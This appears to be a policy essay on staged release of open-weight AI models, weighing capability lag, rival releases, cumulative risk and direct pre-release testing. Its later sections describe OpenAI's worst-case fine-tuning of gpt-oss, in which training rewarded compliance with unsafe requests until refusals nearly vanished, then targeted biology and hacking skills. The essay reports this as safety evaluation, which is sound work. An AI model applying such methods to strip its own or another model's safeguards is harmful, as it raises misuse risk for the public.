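Open models follow closely behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A Mozilla report from September put the lag of Chinese open models at four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). At 14 points a year, 93 days is about 3.6 points. If the developer of the leading open model waited a year and then took the permitted step of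 5.6 points, it would be about 12 points, or ten months, behind, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

This is a strong objection to limiting general capability, but a limit on the harmful task need not slow everything else. For example, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, while reporting large gains on other benchmarks. The reduction may not last, because outsiders can try to train the skill back in.

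A developer that is behind can also learn from the models ahead of it. Suppose a closed model at 120 has been in use without visible misuse, and a developer plans to publish its own model at 120. With the six-month average delay, the chance that both models are past the threshold is 13% if the open model follows after 93 days and just under 9% if it follows after 177 days, so only the longer gap is within the 10% limit.

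The closed model's record is less reassuring than this. Its provider can block misuse that nobody could block once similar weights were public, although it can also see attempts that the publisher of an open model would miss. The closed model's lead can also almost disappear. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model behind only Claude Opus 5.5 when it launched on 23 October. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days after launch, which left little time to learn from anyone's experience with a model that strong.

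### When a rival publishes first

A stage can become pointless if another company publishes a stronger model during it. Suppose a developer has released a model at 120 and is waiting to see whether people misuse it when a rival publishes one at 140. People who want to misuse an open model will probably switch to the stronger one, so a lack of incidents involving the model at 120 stops being informative. The developer could also publish its own model at 140 without adding much harm, as long as the two are equally good at the harmful task.

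Staged release was still useful in August 2019 because the stronger models were not available to the public. By then, NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest version. But OpenAI noted at the time that nobody had publicly released a model as large as its own 1.5-billion-parameter one. Hugging Face and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also explicitly adopted staged release.

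Companies disagree about how much a rival's release should count. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic did not count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own model added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its latest framework that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt similar ones.

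Anthropic's caution is well founded for open weights, because small increases in risk can add up across companies as well as across one company's releases. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels this way. If four developers in turn each publish a model 3 points above the best open one, each can truthfully call its own addition small. Together they have raised the level of the best open model by 12 points, perhaps without anyone waiting long enough to learn from the earlier releases.

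A better response is to measure the step from the strongest open model, whoever made it. If a rival's model at 140 has caused no misuse, and any misuse would certainly have been noticed, a developer can release a model at 146 and stay within the 10% limit. If misuse had only an even chance of being noticed, there is a 25% chance that the rival's model is already past the threshold, and any further step would exceed the limit. A developer could still publish a model at 140, since that capability is already public, but it should not treat the rival's release as permission to go further.

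### Testing the larger model directly

The most serious challenge to staging releases by size is that a developer can test the larger model directly before releasing it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's own reinforcement learning methods to try to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

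They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from expert datasets, including protocols that another model had added mistakes to. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text.

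The comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

| Test | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology tests run by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
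| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert level, even after extra training |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Slightly better than before the training, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | No success without hints, which was also true of o3 |

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology evaluations. These findings contributed to its decision to release the models.

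OpenAI had already judged a more capable model to be below the dangerous level, and inferred that a weaker one was too. Provided the weaker model is also weaker at the harmful task, this is safer than inferring from a weak model to a stronger one, as staged release does, because the weaker model cannot cross a threshold that the stronger one did not reach. By the same reasoning, the 2025 framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that OpenAI distils from ones it has already cleared, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

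Kaur's invented testers succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with a safe one. To see how much a direct test can add, suppose they try the harmful task with the next model and fail. The table gives the strongest model the developer could then release within a 10% risk in the running example. The middle row assumes weaker testers, who would succeed only 60% of the time with a dangerous model.

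| Test of the next model | No earlier stage | Uneventful stage at 120, even chance of noticing misuse | Uneventful stage at 120, misuse certain to come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 119 | 128 |
| Weaker testers fail | 120 | 128 | 136 |
| Stronger testers fail | 150 | 155 | 160 |

A good direct test is much more informative than an uneventful stage, and it takes weeks instead of months. If the testers are weaker, an earlier stage is still useful. It is hard to know which row applies, because a developer can't measure how often its testers would succeed with a dangerous model unless it has one. For hacking, a developer can now check its methods on strong closed models that are known to write exploits, but biology has no comparably clear case.

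Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated what attackers could do. Their training sets were small and contained no real attacks on previously unknown flaws. They used simple tools, and a model that hands parts of a task to other models might have done better. A developer could measure the next step on intermediate tasks like the simulated networks with hints, where models sometimes succeeded.

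Repeated attempts might also matter. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to avoid notice on a live system. How many attackers would be willing to make that many tries depends on their money, patience and fear of being caught, which the test doesn't measure.

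Real attackers may also behave quite differently from the OpenAI staff who played their part. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in an attack, and no novices tried to use the model in a laboratory. The team also did not measure how many people would want to misuse the model, or whether they would prefer it to the alternatives. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ease of use might matter as well as its scores. A test before release could not have predicted what the people who download gpt-oss-120b would do with it.

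Hard tests are especially poor at predicting misuse that relies on volume, such as the attacks on old weaknesses that the NCSC described. A developer could also test the ability to carry out such attacks directly, by giving the model many ordinary systems, a few of them badly protected, and measuring the cost of each successful break-in. Actual misuse would still depend on how many badly protected systems exist outside the test and how quickly their owners fix them.

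The results of a direct test can also become outdated, because tools and methods keep improving. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what people may eventually get out of a model. The gpt-oss results show what OpenAI could get out of the model in August 2025, but anyone can combine the published weights with tools built since then.
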